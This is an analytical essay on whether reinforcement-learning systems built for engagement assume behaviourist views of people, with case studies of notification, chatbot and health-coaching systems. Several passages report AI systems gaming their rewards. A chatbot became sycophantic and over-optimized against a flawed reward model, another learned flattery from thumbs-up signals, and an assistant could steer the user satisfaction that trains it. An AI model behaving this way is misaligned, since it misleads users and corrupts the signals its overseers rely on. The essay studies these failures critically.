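# Behaviourist assumptions about people in reinforcement-based AI, and their critics

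## What behaviourism claims and how reinforcement learning works

Many apps learn when to send notifications. The software records each user's visits and the messages it has sent, and every few hours it either sends the next message or holds it back. If visits tend to follow messages sent in certain circumstances, the software becomes more likely to send messages in those circumstances again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, run by the professional network LinkedIn. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), a form of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time.

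Critics of such systems call them behaviourist. Behaviourism, which was most popular between the 1920s and the 1950s, is a family of views in psychology on which the subject to study or explain is behaviour, not inner mental life. The notification system represents the user as a list of recorded acts and counts one more recorded act as success. It does not record why the user came or whether the visit was worthwhile. To critics, the messages also resemble the lights and food pellets that behaviourists used to train rats and pigeons. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what behaviourists claimed and how much of it a system like LinkedIn's has to assume.

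### Kinds of behaviourism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, a behaviourist in the loose sense is anyone who demands behavioural evidence for a claim about somebody's mind. This demand is fairly uncontroversial, since most of us judge a friend's mood by how the friend acts. The disputes concern stricter doctrines, three of which matter here.

Methodological behaviourism holds that psychologists should study behaviour and leave out beliefs and desires, because mental states are private and science needs evidence that anyone can check. John Watson, the American psychologist who set out this programme in 1913, said its theoretical goal was "prediction and control".

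Logical, or analytical, behaviourism is a view about what mental words mean. Suppose a woman believes that she has a dental appointment at two. On this view, her belief is a set of tendencies to act, such as arriving on time, and the word "belief" doesn't refer to any further inner state. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, thinks the most telling objection concerns causes. We ordinarily say that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. If his jealousy just is his tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the behaviour, since nothing causes itself. Circularity is another problem. Arriving at two expresses a belief about the appointment only if the woman wants to keep it, and "wants" is another mental word that has to be defined in terms of behaviour.

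B. F. Skinner (1904–90), the best known of the behaviourists, called his position radical behaviourism. It combines the other two forms of behaviourism with the thesis that the sources of behaviour lie in the environment and in the individual's history with it. Like Watson, Skinner took behaviour as his subject matter, and he paraphrased mental terms in behavioural ones where he could not drop them. He did not deny that things go on inside people, but he objected that inner explanations presuppose what they are supposed to explain. If we say that a man reached for an object because he thought of it as a wallet, we still have to explain how he came to treat it as one.

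Radical behaviourists also had a theory of learning. As *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific* (Gallistel, 1998) summarises it, they assumed that organisms have no innate principles to guide their learning, that one general-purpose process handles every kind of problem, and that learning consists of changes in the link between a response and the stimuli that elicit it. A person can accept that rewards affect behaviour without accepting any of these strong assumptions.

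### The law of effect and operant conditioning

The experimental tradition behind that theory is older than Watson's programme. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes, with food in view outside. A cat could get out by a particular act, such as clawing at a string or pressing down a platform. At first it scratched and bit at everything until it happened on the right movement. Over repeated trials its escape time fell, for example from 300 seconds to six or seven. Thorndike generalised from such results in his law of effect, which does not require the cat to understand how its action opens the box. Under this law, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection.

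Skinner turned this into a long experimental programme. He put a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever and a light. If the rat pressed the lever while the light was on, food arrived, and the rat became more likely to press again when it was hungry and the light was on. This is operant conditioning, learning in which an act becomes more or less frequent because of what follows it. The food is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the act before it more frequent. The light is a discriminative stimulus, a signal that the act will now be reinforced. Skinner could vary the rule for when presses produced food, which he called a schedule of reinforcement, and measure how fast the animal pressed under each one. He could also build up acts that no animal would produce unprompted, by reinforcing rough approximations and then closer ones. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair,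 2025) recounts how he taught pigeons to play simple tunes on four-key pianos this way.

Skinner thought the same process was at work in everything people do. "Behavior is shaped and maintained by its consequences", he wrote, and he compared the process with evolution. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*, he argued that natural selection prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the past, and that operant conditioning partly corrects this by letting consequences select new behaviour within a single lifetime.

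A reinforcer is whatever makes the preceding act more frequent, so nobody can tell whether something is a reinforcer just by inspecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even food given to a hungry animal sometimes has no observable effect on how often the animal responds. A claim that something is a reinforcer is therefore a finding about a particular learner in a particular setting.

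In Skinner's terms, a notification corresponds to the light rather than the food, because it comes before the user opens the app, as the light comes before the lever press. If anything reinforces the habit of opening the app, it is what the user finds there, such as a message from a friend or news of a former colleague's promotion. LinkedIn's notification software controls when notifications arrive, but it has much less control over what the user finds, which depends mostly on other systems, such as those that rank posts in a feed.

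### How reinforcement learning works

Psychologists and animal researchers had largely turned away from behaviourism by the time computer scientists took up its experiments. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, began reading the animal literature in the 1970s. Later that decade, he and Andrew Barto set out to build a program that would explore its surroundings as a rat or pigeon does. Sutton told Crair that the result is "basically instrumental learning", another name for operant conditioning. He and Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for this work. The mathematics comes from the theory of optimal control, which Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s to steer physical and industrial systems, and which had nothing to do with animals.

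In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner, called the agent, interacts in steps with its environment, which is everything it acts on. LinkedIn's system is a practical example of each part.

The state describes the situation in which the agent makes its choice. For LinkedIn it includes the time of the user's last visit, the number of visits in the past week, the number of notifications sent in the past 24 hours and the number of unseen items shown on the app's icon, along with profile features such as the size of the user's network. An action is something the agent can do, which here means either sending the notification at the top of the user's queue or putting it back. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Yuan and colleagues reward a visit to the platform before the next decision. They mention that one could instead reward clicks, or subtract something when a user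 switches notifications off, so the designers choose the reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state.

The agent's task is to make the sum of future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the sum the agent can expect from that state onwards, and the value of an action in a state is the sum it can expect after taking that action there.

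The discount factor, γ, can change what the agent decides. Suppose a message sent now would bring the user in at once but annoy them enough to keep them away for the next two periods, while holding it back would bring no visit now and one in each of the next two. With γ at 0.9, sending is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the agent should wait. With γ at 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent should send. LinkedIn's previous system predicted only how much a message would raise the chance of a visit in the near future, and sent the message if the gain passed a threshold that engineers tuned by hand. Yuan and colleagues remark that with the threshold at zero, users would almost certainly have found the messages annoying and visited less in the long run.

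The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. The simplest method compares each reward with what the agent expected and moves the estimate part of the way towards the result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the rule in this form:

δ = r − V, and then V ← V + αδ

V is the current estimate, r is the reward that arrived, and δ is the prediction error. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose the software keeps a single estimate V for sending a certain user a message in the evening. V starts at 0, and α is 0.5. The user visits after the first two messages and ignores the third.

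| Evening | Reward r | Estimate before | Error δ | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The second visit moved the estimate half as far as the first because the estimate already predicted half the reward. The idea that learning depends on surprise is also found in psychology, where Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used it in 1972 to model how animals learn that one event predicts another. Fuller versions of the rule add the discounted value of the next state to the reward, so that an action can get credit for a visit that comes several steps later. LinkedIn's system works this way, but it uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate the value of sending and of not sending in each state.

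The table also illustrates an objection critics raise. The estimate falls to 0.375 whether the user was ill on the third evening or had decided to spend less time online.

A learner that acts on stored values of past actions, like the one in the table, is model-free. A model-based learner plans using a model of what leads to what, so it can change its plan as soon as the model changes.

Any RL agent also has to try actions that do not look best, or it would never discover that some of them are better. LinkedIn's engineers collected a week of data from a small share of users. At each decision, the software had a small chance of ignoring its usual rule and choosing at random. The engineers trained the new policy on those logs rather than live, partly to spare users the mistakes of a half-trained system. In the trial that followed, the new policy sent 3.49% fewer notifications than the old one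 but produced 0.30% more sessions, and users took 4.37% fewer "unfollow" actions. The trial lasted a week and compared the new policy with a system that engineers had already tuned, so it measures the gain from better timing, not how much notifications change what people do.

Later systems use a different learning method on much the same problem. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents LinkedIn's successor, which takes a target for future reward as an input and predicts the action that goes with it in past records. Its rewards combine predicted clicks with actual visits, with a penalty for sending too much. Sessions rose by 0.72% over an earlier RL agent. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further, used on Douyin,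 ByteDance's Chinese video app with over a billion users. This system also sets when it will next consider sending a message. Its target is the user's activity minus a weighted penalty if the user turns notifications off. In trials, users' active days rose by 0.28%, and the rate at which they turned notifications off fell by 1.9%. The designers clearly know that people get tired of messages, but irritation counts against a message only if it shows in something the user does.

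### Five claims about people

"Behaviourist" can mean several things when critics apply it to systems like these, and the meanings do not stand or fall together. The charge contains at least five claims about people:

- Evidence claim: what people do is sufficient evidence of what they want.
- Learning claim: past consequences build up human behaviour.
- Sufficiency claim: one can explain behaviour without reference to reasons, beliefs or goals.
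- Control claim: whoever arranges the consequences can steer the person.
- Denial of autonomy: no self-directing person stands behind behaviour as its author.

This report groups behaviourist views under these headings, which behaviourists themselves did not use. Skinner held at least the last four views. The denial of autonomy is the thesis of his *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), which the research database EBSCO summarises as rejecting both free will and moral autonomy. The evidence claim fits him less well because it is about wants, which are the private states that Watson told psychologists to leave alone. It fits logical behaviourism better, since if wanting something is just a tendency to pursue it, no evidence beyond pursuit is needed.

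A designer can hold one of the claims without the others. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a health app that learns when to prompt people about the salt in their diet. Its reward is whether the user opens the app within 30 minutes of the moment of decision. The paper treats opening the app as a proxy for choosing food with less sodium, not as evidence of what users want. It warns that the proxy can fail, because a prompt may still work as a reminder when opening the app no longer indicates anything about diet. The design relies on something close to the control claim, that well-timed prompts change what people do. It does not need the learning claim, because a prompt can work just by reminding people.

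A company that rewards its software for visits need not accept the evidence claim either. It may want the visits for commercial reasons and have no opinion about whether users want to make them. People rely on the evidence claim when they defend the system by saying that users would not keep coming back unless they liked it.

The control claim does not follow from the learning claim either. Consequences might shape nearly all of a person's habits, but most of those consequences could come from family, work and the weather, which no company arranges. The sufficiency claim goes further than the learning claim, since a psychologist can agree that rewards shape habits and still think that beliefs and plans explain much of what people do. Critics who say that apps threaten people's autonomy must reject Skinner's denial of autonomy, because if he was right, people never had any autonomy to threaten.

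### The reversal of roles

All five claims are about the person, but in reinforcement learning the learner is the machine, which changes what the comparison with Skinner can show.

Psychologists and engineers use the word "control" in opposite ways. In Skinner's laboratory, the environment controls the animal, whose behaviour comes to follow a schedule set by the experimenter. In RL, the learning agent controls its environment by choosing actions that bring about rewarding states. Yuan and colleagues describe the users of LinkedIn's system as "part of the environment", so the software corresponds to the rat and the user to the experimental chamber. Sending a message is equivalent to pressing the lever, and the user's visit is equivalent to the food pellet.

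RL's descent from experiments on pigeons concerns the software that learns, so it does not show that RL treats users as pigeons. (Whether RL is a behaviourist theory even of that software is a separate dispute.) RL's only assumption about the environment, which here includes the user, is that the next state and the reward depend, with some probability, on the present state and the software's action. A user who reads each notification, weighs it against the afternoon's work and decides for good reasons fits that description as well as one who taps out of habit.

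The software's actions may also reward the person. When a message brings the user to the app and the user finds something pleasant there, the user starts to open the app a little more often when messages arrive. The software and the user are then both learning, each from consequences the other supplies. Only the software's reward appears in the code, where the designers have defined a visit as a reward. What the user finds is a reinforcer only if it makes visits more frequent, and the designers don't have to check whether it does.

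I think the critics' worry is most serious here, because conditioning could occur without anyone intending it. Training favours whatever pattern of messages brings the most visits. If people respond most to an irregular supply of good news, training will tend to produce one, and the learning claim will be true of those users even though no designer ever held it. But training will favour useful messages if people respond to those that give them a good reason to visit. The LinkedIn trial is compatible with both accounts, because users who came back slightly more often after fewer messages may have been getting better information or better-timed cues, and a count of visits cannot distinguish between the two.

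## The person as an environment to be acted on

Engineers can model a person as an RL environment in much the same way as they model a chessboard or a heating system. These systems can still rest on very different assumptions about people, depending on what the designers record and reward.

### From a user to an RL problem

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes the usual way to apply reinforcement learning terms to a recommender system, the software that picks which posts, films or products to show. The state is the current user and their history on the system. The action is the item recommended, the reward is the user's feedback on it, and the transition is the effect of the recommendation on the state.

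Suppose a woman has watched three cooking videos on an app and skipped a news clip. Engineers turn that record into a list of numbers, the state s. The software chooses a video about bread, the action a. She watches 40 seconds of it, which the app logs as the reward. When the software makes its next choice, her record is one video longer, and she may also be hungrier, more bored or more interested in bread. A reward function r(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The software starts with neither function. It estimates both from the logs of many users or, if it is model-free, estimates only how valuable each action is.

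The woman's decision to keep watching is part of the reward function, r, and any effect the video has on her is part of the transition function, P. Neither function separately represents what she was trying to do when she opened the app.

Each step also loses information. In theory the state contains everything about the present that is relevant to what happens next, but a log of clicks contains much less. If a user on holiday and a user recovering from surgery have matching logs, the software treats them alike and learns from the average of their responses. The reward is also ambiguous. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, point out that the same behavioural signal can express anything from satisfaction to active dislike, while recommender systems typically optimise one fixed combination of signals for everybody.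 The transition covers only the changes in a person that appear in the recorded state.

Most of these gaps come from the data and the designers' choices, since the mathematics allows engineers to include a user's declared goal in the state, or to ask users a week later whether they were glad of what they saw. The online retailer Alibaba trained a shopping assistant to suggest follow-up questions that shoppers can click, without using clicks as the RL reward. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality Over Clicks* that a new product gets too few clicks to learn from, and that a suggestion can attract clicks even if it is misleading or the assistant can't answer it. They had a second language model score each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it moved the conversation forward, then multiplied the three scores. In a live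 comparison with another RL-trained model, orders rose by 8.47%. That reward doesn't depend on the evidence claim, because the engineers set the standard of usefulness themselves. However, they still began training from suggestions that shoppers had clicked, and they judged the result by use and sales.

### A user who can be annoyed

In a small example of how the formalism treats a person's feelings, a user is either fresh or annoyed. Each day the software either sends a notification or doesn't, and it receives a reward of 1 if the user opens the app.

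| User today | Action | Chance of opening the app | User tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Notify | 0.5 | Annoyed with probability 0.4, otherwise fresh |
| Fresh | Stay silent | 0.1 | Fresh |
| Annoyed | Notify | 0.2 | Annoyed |
| Annoyed | Stay silent | 0.1 | Fresh with probability 0.5, otherwise annoyed |

On any single day, notifying brings more opens whether the user is fresh or annoyed, so software that looks only one day ahead will always notify. A fresh user then becomes annoyed after two and a half days on average and never recovers, so opens settle at 0.2 a day.

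Now suppose the software notifies only fresh users. In the long run, moves from fresh to annoyed must balance moves back. If f is the share of days on which the user is fresh, then 0.4f = 0.5(1 − f), which gives f = 5/9. Average opens are

5/9 × 0.5 + 4/9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32 a day,

well above 0.2. Whether the software finds this policy depends on how far ahead it looks. With a discount factor below about 0.48, the best policy is still to notify every day. The length of a trial matters in the same way. If all users start fresh, constant notification is ahead after two days, by 0.88 opens to 0.84, and falls behind only on the fourth.

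The better policy gives the user days of silence only because annoyance lowers later opens. If an annoyed user who got a notification instead opened the app with probability 0.4, perhaps just to clear the red badge, constant notification would yield 0.4 opens a day. That is more than the better policy's 0.32, so the best policy would keep the user annoyed for good. Even with the original numbers, the better policy leaves the user annoyed on four days in nine. Permanent silence would avoid all annoyance, but it brings only 0.1 opens a day. The designers could subtract a penalty for each annoyed day, and if the penalty were worth more than half an open, silence would become the best policy. But they would have to detect annoyance, which an app that logs only opens can at best infer.

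As with LinkedIn's users, the numbers would be the same whether the annoyed user had lost a habit or had concluded that most of the messages were junk. The example assumes only a mild, statistical form of the control claim, namely that sending a message changes the chance of a visit.

### Chatbots tuned for engagement

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters with the explicit goal of raising engagement. The paper measures engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters over a test week, averaged across all users in the test. Depth is the amount of use among those who use them at all.

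Both figures can be measured only after many people have used a finished model, so the team could not train on them directly. Instead, it trained reward models, which score any possible reply. The main one was based on the judgements of trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Others used live records to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, or would react with a heart or a thumbs-up.

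In RL terms, the state is the character's description plus the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward is the predicted score. This setup leaves out the person's condition after the reply. Nie and colleagues trained on fixed fragments of conversation and scored only the final reply, so the algorithm did not plan for how a reply would affect the user by the next day. The company's staff accounted for return visits in a slower loop, in which they released a version, compared it with the old one on randomly chosen users, collected new conversations and trained the next version.

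That loop raised engagement. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch beat their predecessors in week-long trials. Version 14 raised breadth of engagement by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. An earlier 2.1% gain in breadth came mainly from letting the chatbot decide when to send a picture.

Version 12 was the failure. The reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons drawn from user conversations, whereas the usual range for successful versions was 50% to 65%. Yet in the live trial breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal conversations the new version won only 43.7% of comparisons. Its use of emojis had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies on which the reward model's scores were unreliable. They now aim for a win rate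 of about 60% and keep it below 65%. The episode is a useful check on the control claim, since training harder against a model of what people would find engaging produced a chatbot that people used less.

The team also found that users' reactions made poor rewards. People tended to give a thumbs-up after a final answer but not after a clarifying question, so a model trained on this feedback came to favour long answers over clarifying questions. They also gave it at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, which encouraged flattery. After version 12, the team used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help select training examples, but did not use them in RL.

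Meta's engineers hold a weaker version of the evidence claim. They treat reactions as "indicators of user experience", and they discovered how easily these indicators mislead. They need the control claim only in the sense that better replies affect use over a week, on average. Their training doesn't require the learning claim, because someone may come back to a character simply because it was funny, and it doesn't depend on the sufficiency claim or the denial of autonomy. Its target is behaviourist, because Nie and colleagues count more use as success and report no measure of whether users were glad of the extra time.

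### Next-day return as a measure of help

The same target needs more defence when the users are in distress. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report how they tuned the prompt of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the language model receives before each conversation. Their method searches over prompts instead of retraining the model with RL, but it uses next-day return as the reward.

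In each cycle, AI agents analyse recent conversations, look for recurring failures and draft new prompts. Clinical experts review the drafts, and one to three of them run against the current prompt in a trial of about 48 hours. The prompt whose users most often come back the next day becomes the new standard, unless it does worse on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

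Seven of eight cycles produced a winner. The measured gains compound to 29.4%, but that figure is too high because the prompt that wins a noisy trial has usually benefited from some luck. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each result towards the average of all the prompts tried, with the noisiest results pulled furthest. The corrected gain is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two cycles were statistically convincing on their own. No group of users stayed on the original prompt throughout, so the total gain is calculated by combining the separate trials.

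Zhu and colleagues defend return visits as a measure. The app logs them automatically, whereas clinical questionnaires burden users, and many people stop completing them. Ash users who engage more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Too few people currently stay with the app for anyone to measure its longer-term effects, so getting them to return comes first. The researchers acknowledge that return is a convenient proxy and that they ultimately care about symptom change.

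The last argument seems the strongest, since a chatbot that people abandon after one conversation can't do them much good over time. But it justifies raising return only to a workable level. The link with the PHQ-9 is weaker support. People who are getting better may be more inclined to keep using the app, in which case the improvement explains the use. The link may also weaken once the developers select prompts for return, because some ways of bringing people back do nothing for depression. When return is the measure, someone who feels better and stops needing Ash counts as a loss.

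After eight cycles, the prompts instructed Ash to let the user decide how deep a conversation goes, to drop a subject when asked, and not to announce that something deeper lies "underneath" a practical complaint. For example, a user who is frustrated because the dog keeps peeing on the floor should get help with the dog. In these cases, selection for return seems to have favoured what a considerate listener would do. In the fourth cycle, however, a prompt that encouraged brevity had an acceptable return rate but produced sycophantic replies in 13.78% of messages, against 2.72% for the existing prompt. A separate check on sycophancy ruled it out, but the return rate alone would not have.

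Ash's developers assume that coming back is adequate evidence of benefit. They also need the mild claim that prompts affect return on average. They don't need the related claim that behaviour is sufficient evidence of what people want, and their method conflicts with it, because the agents look for explanations in what users said they wanted from a conversation. The behavioural count is used only to choose the trial's winner.

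### Coaching people to exercise

Medical researchers had already applied the same formalism to a goal that patients had agreed to. In *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017) gave 27 sedentary patients with type 2 diabetes a phone app that recorded walks of ten minutes or more. Each patient set an exercise target with a doctor. For 20 of the patients, the software chose one of four actions every morning: a reminder that they needed to exercise to reach their goals, praise for keeping to the plan, praise for exercising more than the average person in their group, or no message. The state included recent activity, progress towards the target, age, gender and the number of days since each type of message. The reward was the next day's activity relative to that day's. The other seven patients received the same reminder once a week.

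For three months the software followed a partly random rule, then it learned from the results. Patients in the personalised group began to walk more and faster, but the control group did not. Blood sugar also improved more in the personalised group. Activity rose most after praise that compared patients with others, and on average it fell after reminders and plain praise. One cluster of patients responded badly to every message. The trial was small. The control group also received messages far less often, so comparing the groups cannot separate the benefit of learning which messages to send from the benefit of daily contact.

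Some of the messages were untrue. The software could tell patients that they were exercising more than the average member of their group, although they had no groups, and could remind patients to exercise when they had already met the target. Yom-Tov and colleagues left the choice of message unrestricted so that the algorithm could learn. No system discussed here comes closer to using a sentence purely as a stimulus, selected for its effect whether or not it is true. Yet praise for beating the group presumably works because the patient understands and believes it. A patient who found out that there was no group would have good reason to ignore it. The algorithm needs no record of the patient's beliefs, but the patient's response probably depends on them, so the algorithm's success would not support the sufficiency claim.

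The design needs the control claim, but only for messages and walking. It does not need the evidence claim, because the exercise target came from an agreement with a doctor. It does not need the learning claim either, because the algorithm predicted only the next day's activity and was not designed to change the patient's condition over the longer term. Yom-Tov and colleagues therefore call the algorithm closer to a "contextual bandit", a simpler relative of RL that chooses the best action for the present situation without planning ahead.

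HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of activity during the day, has been tested in a series of trials. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) cites a trial from 2019 and an RL version from 2020. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes how the algorithm sets the probability of sending a suggestion at each possible moment, using the time of day, the weather, recent activity and a running estimate of when the person is receptive.

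*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the design of the latest stage, a trial called ADAPT with patients in cardiac rehabilitation. Patients wear an activity tracker for about three months. The software randomly decides twice a day whether to send an activity suggestion, and once a day whether to send a morning message and a prompt to make a plan. Because the same patient sometimes gets a suggestion and sometimes doesn't, researchers can estimate the suggestion's effect. The trial collects surveys and psychosocial measures in addition to step counts. Researchers are using the data to build simulated patients and to set the learning algorithm's starting estimates for a forthcoming trial of the RL system itself.

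Many of these components rely on the patient's ability to make plans. If a prompt to schedule tomorrow's walk works, it does so by leading the patient to form an intention. HeartSteps' designers can accept this and still treat the prompt as one of several possible actions, with a probability assigned to it. Like Yom-Tov's team, they need only a modest form of the control claim and none of the other four claims.

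Before-and-after gains in this area call for caution, because people who join an exercise study may walk more for a while whatever the software does. *Bloom* (2025) tested an activity coach built on a language model, without RL, in a four-week study. Participants averaged 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, but the group with the coach gained no more than the control group. The estimated difference was 692 steps in the control group's favour, with a standard error of 432, which is too uncertain to count as a real disadvantage.

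### Modelling the person as a planner

The systems so far predict responses without modelling how a person arrives at them. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) instead models the person as an agent with a goal. A frictionful task, such as physiotherapy for an injured shoulder, demands effort over a long period for little immediate reward. In the model, the patient weighs a recovered shoulder against the unpleasantness of the exercises and discounts the future at a personal rate. The software has to work out what is keeping the patient from reaching the goal.

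In the simplest case, each exercise session brings the patient one step closer to recovery. From k sessions away, the value of carrying on is

V = γᵏg − b(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),

where g is the worth of recovery, b is the burden of one session and γ is now the patient's own discount factor. Suppose recovery is worth 10, each session costs 1, quitting is worth 0 and the patient is five sessions away. With γ at 0.9, carrying on is worth 5.9 − 4.1 = 1.8, so the patient exercises. With γ at 0.7 it is worth 1.7 − 2.8 = −1.1, and the patient skips the session. Halving the burden raises the second patient's value to about 0.3, which is enough. Three sessions from the end, this patient would carry on without help, because the goal is closer.

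The software can therefore lighten the burden, for example with an encouraging message or a badge, or try to get the patient to give the future more weight, for example by guiding them to imagine it vividly. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in their basic model divides recovery into at most three stages. In the first, the software does nothing, because help would not work or would not be worth giving. In the second it intervenes, and in the third the patient needs no help. The stages begin and end at different points for different patients, so a rule that suits one may waste effort on another.

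Nofshin and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated people. When the simulated person matched the model, the software found good policies faster than the standard methods. When the person departed slightly from the model, the software still did better than those methods in nine of 12 tests. It performed poorly when the burden of exercise varied from moment to moment, as it might with mood. The model omits both learning by the patient and habituation, in which a message loses its effect through repetition. The researchers say that psychologists have not verified it as a model of real people.

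This design conflicts with the sufficiency claim because it explains a missed session by the patient's goal, burden and impatience. It does not use the learning claim. It infers burden and impatience partly from behaviour but takes the goal as given, so it does not depend on the full evidence claim. It depends on the control claim because its purpose is to change what the patient does.

Even when the model gives the patient goals, the patient is still part of the software's environment, which Nofshin and colleagues define as the human agent and the surrounding world together. Modelling those goals may make influence more precise, because the software can now act on a person's impatience as well as on the timing of a message. As a safeguard, the researchers say designers should reserve the method for people who have set themselves a long-term aim, and the software has to leave that aim alone.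 It is still unclear who decides that a patient's priorities are faulty. The model classes a very low discount factor as "maladapted" because it stops the patient from reaching the stated goal. But a patient who skips physiotherapy may have revised the goal because the treatment hurts more than a slightly stiff shoulder does.

### Rewards from the user's own signals

David Silver, who helped lead the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, whose pigeon-inspired research helped to found reinforcement learning, want to extend learning from consequences to general AI assistants. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to the usual way of training language models, in which a person judges an answer before anyone has tried it out. A system trained this way cannot discover a good strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards,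 which come from what happens after the system acts.

A health assistant could use resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels as grounded rewards, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting whether a cake tasted good or how tired they felt after a workout. Unlike ordinary ratings, these reports come from people who have eaten the cake or done the workout. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals also includes likes, visits, sales, profit, pleasure and pain, so a grounded signal need not be one that the user would choose.

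Silver and Sutton therefore add a second level, in which a user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines relevant signals into a reward. The user's satisfaction is then used to adjust the combination over time. In the notification example, the user's complaints would change the reward, so annoyance could count even if it never reduced visits. Silver and Sutton also want the assistant to learn a predictive model of the world that includes the user, such as how a recommendation might change the user's heart rate, sleep and later conversation, which would be a form of model-based RL.

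The proposal has merit as an answer to critics of click-driven systems, because it lets people say what they want and checks advice against results that matter to them. It does not depend on the evidence claim, since it uses people's stated goals and reports as well as their behaviour, and it is compatible with any account of how people learn or why they act. But it requires a stronger control claim than the notification systems do, because the assistant is supposed to plan over months or years how its actions will affect a person's body and habits.

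The weak point is the top-level satisfaction signal, because an assistant that adapts to a user's satisfaction for years can also influence it over that time. It could raise satisfaction by lowering the user's expectations as well as by giving better help. Silver and Sutton accept that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer chances to step in, and that the reward is not guaranteed to perfectly match what people want. They expect trial and error to correct bad rewards, just as people revise targets that others have learned to game. This works only if the user notices and reports problems, but the assistant can influence what the user reports.

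## Choices as evidence of what people want

Revealed preference is economists' more careful version of the argument that users would not keep coming back to an app they disliked. If someone could have had either of two things and took one, economists infer that the person prefers it, as when a shopper who can afford either tea or coffee buys tea. The American economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea and used it in a 1948 article to restate the theory of consumer demand. Economists who use it don't have to ask shoppers about their feelings, but they do have to assume that shoppers choose consistently and in line with what they want.

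*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces much of current AI practice to this tradition. Many papers on recommender systems, for instance, treat choices as evidence of what people want, assuming that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

### From choices to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, applies the same idea to ratings. As with Meta's AI characters, human raters pick the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with the choices:

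P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. With a gap of 2 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B, so surprising choices change the scores most. The developers then use RL to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

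The formula calculates how much better one answer is than another from how often raters choose it. If 88 of 100 raters choose A over B, the gap between their scores is 2. The gap is the same whether all the raters slightly prefer A and sometimes waver, or 88 of them strongly prefer A and the other 12 strongly prefer B.

### Inferring goals from acts

Inverse reinforcement learning takes any kind of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a woman walks past the café beside her office every morning to reach another one ten minutes away. The software might infer that she likes the second café's coffee enough to make the longer walk worthwhile. Armstrong and Mindermann explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) why engineers often prefer this to copying behaviour. A goal carries over to new surroundings, and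 a machine given the goal may pursue it better than the person did. If the second café closed, software that had inferred what the woman liked could look for something similar, which software that had only copied her route could not do.

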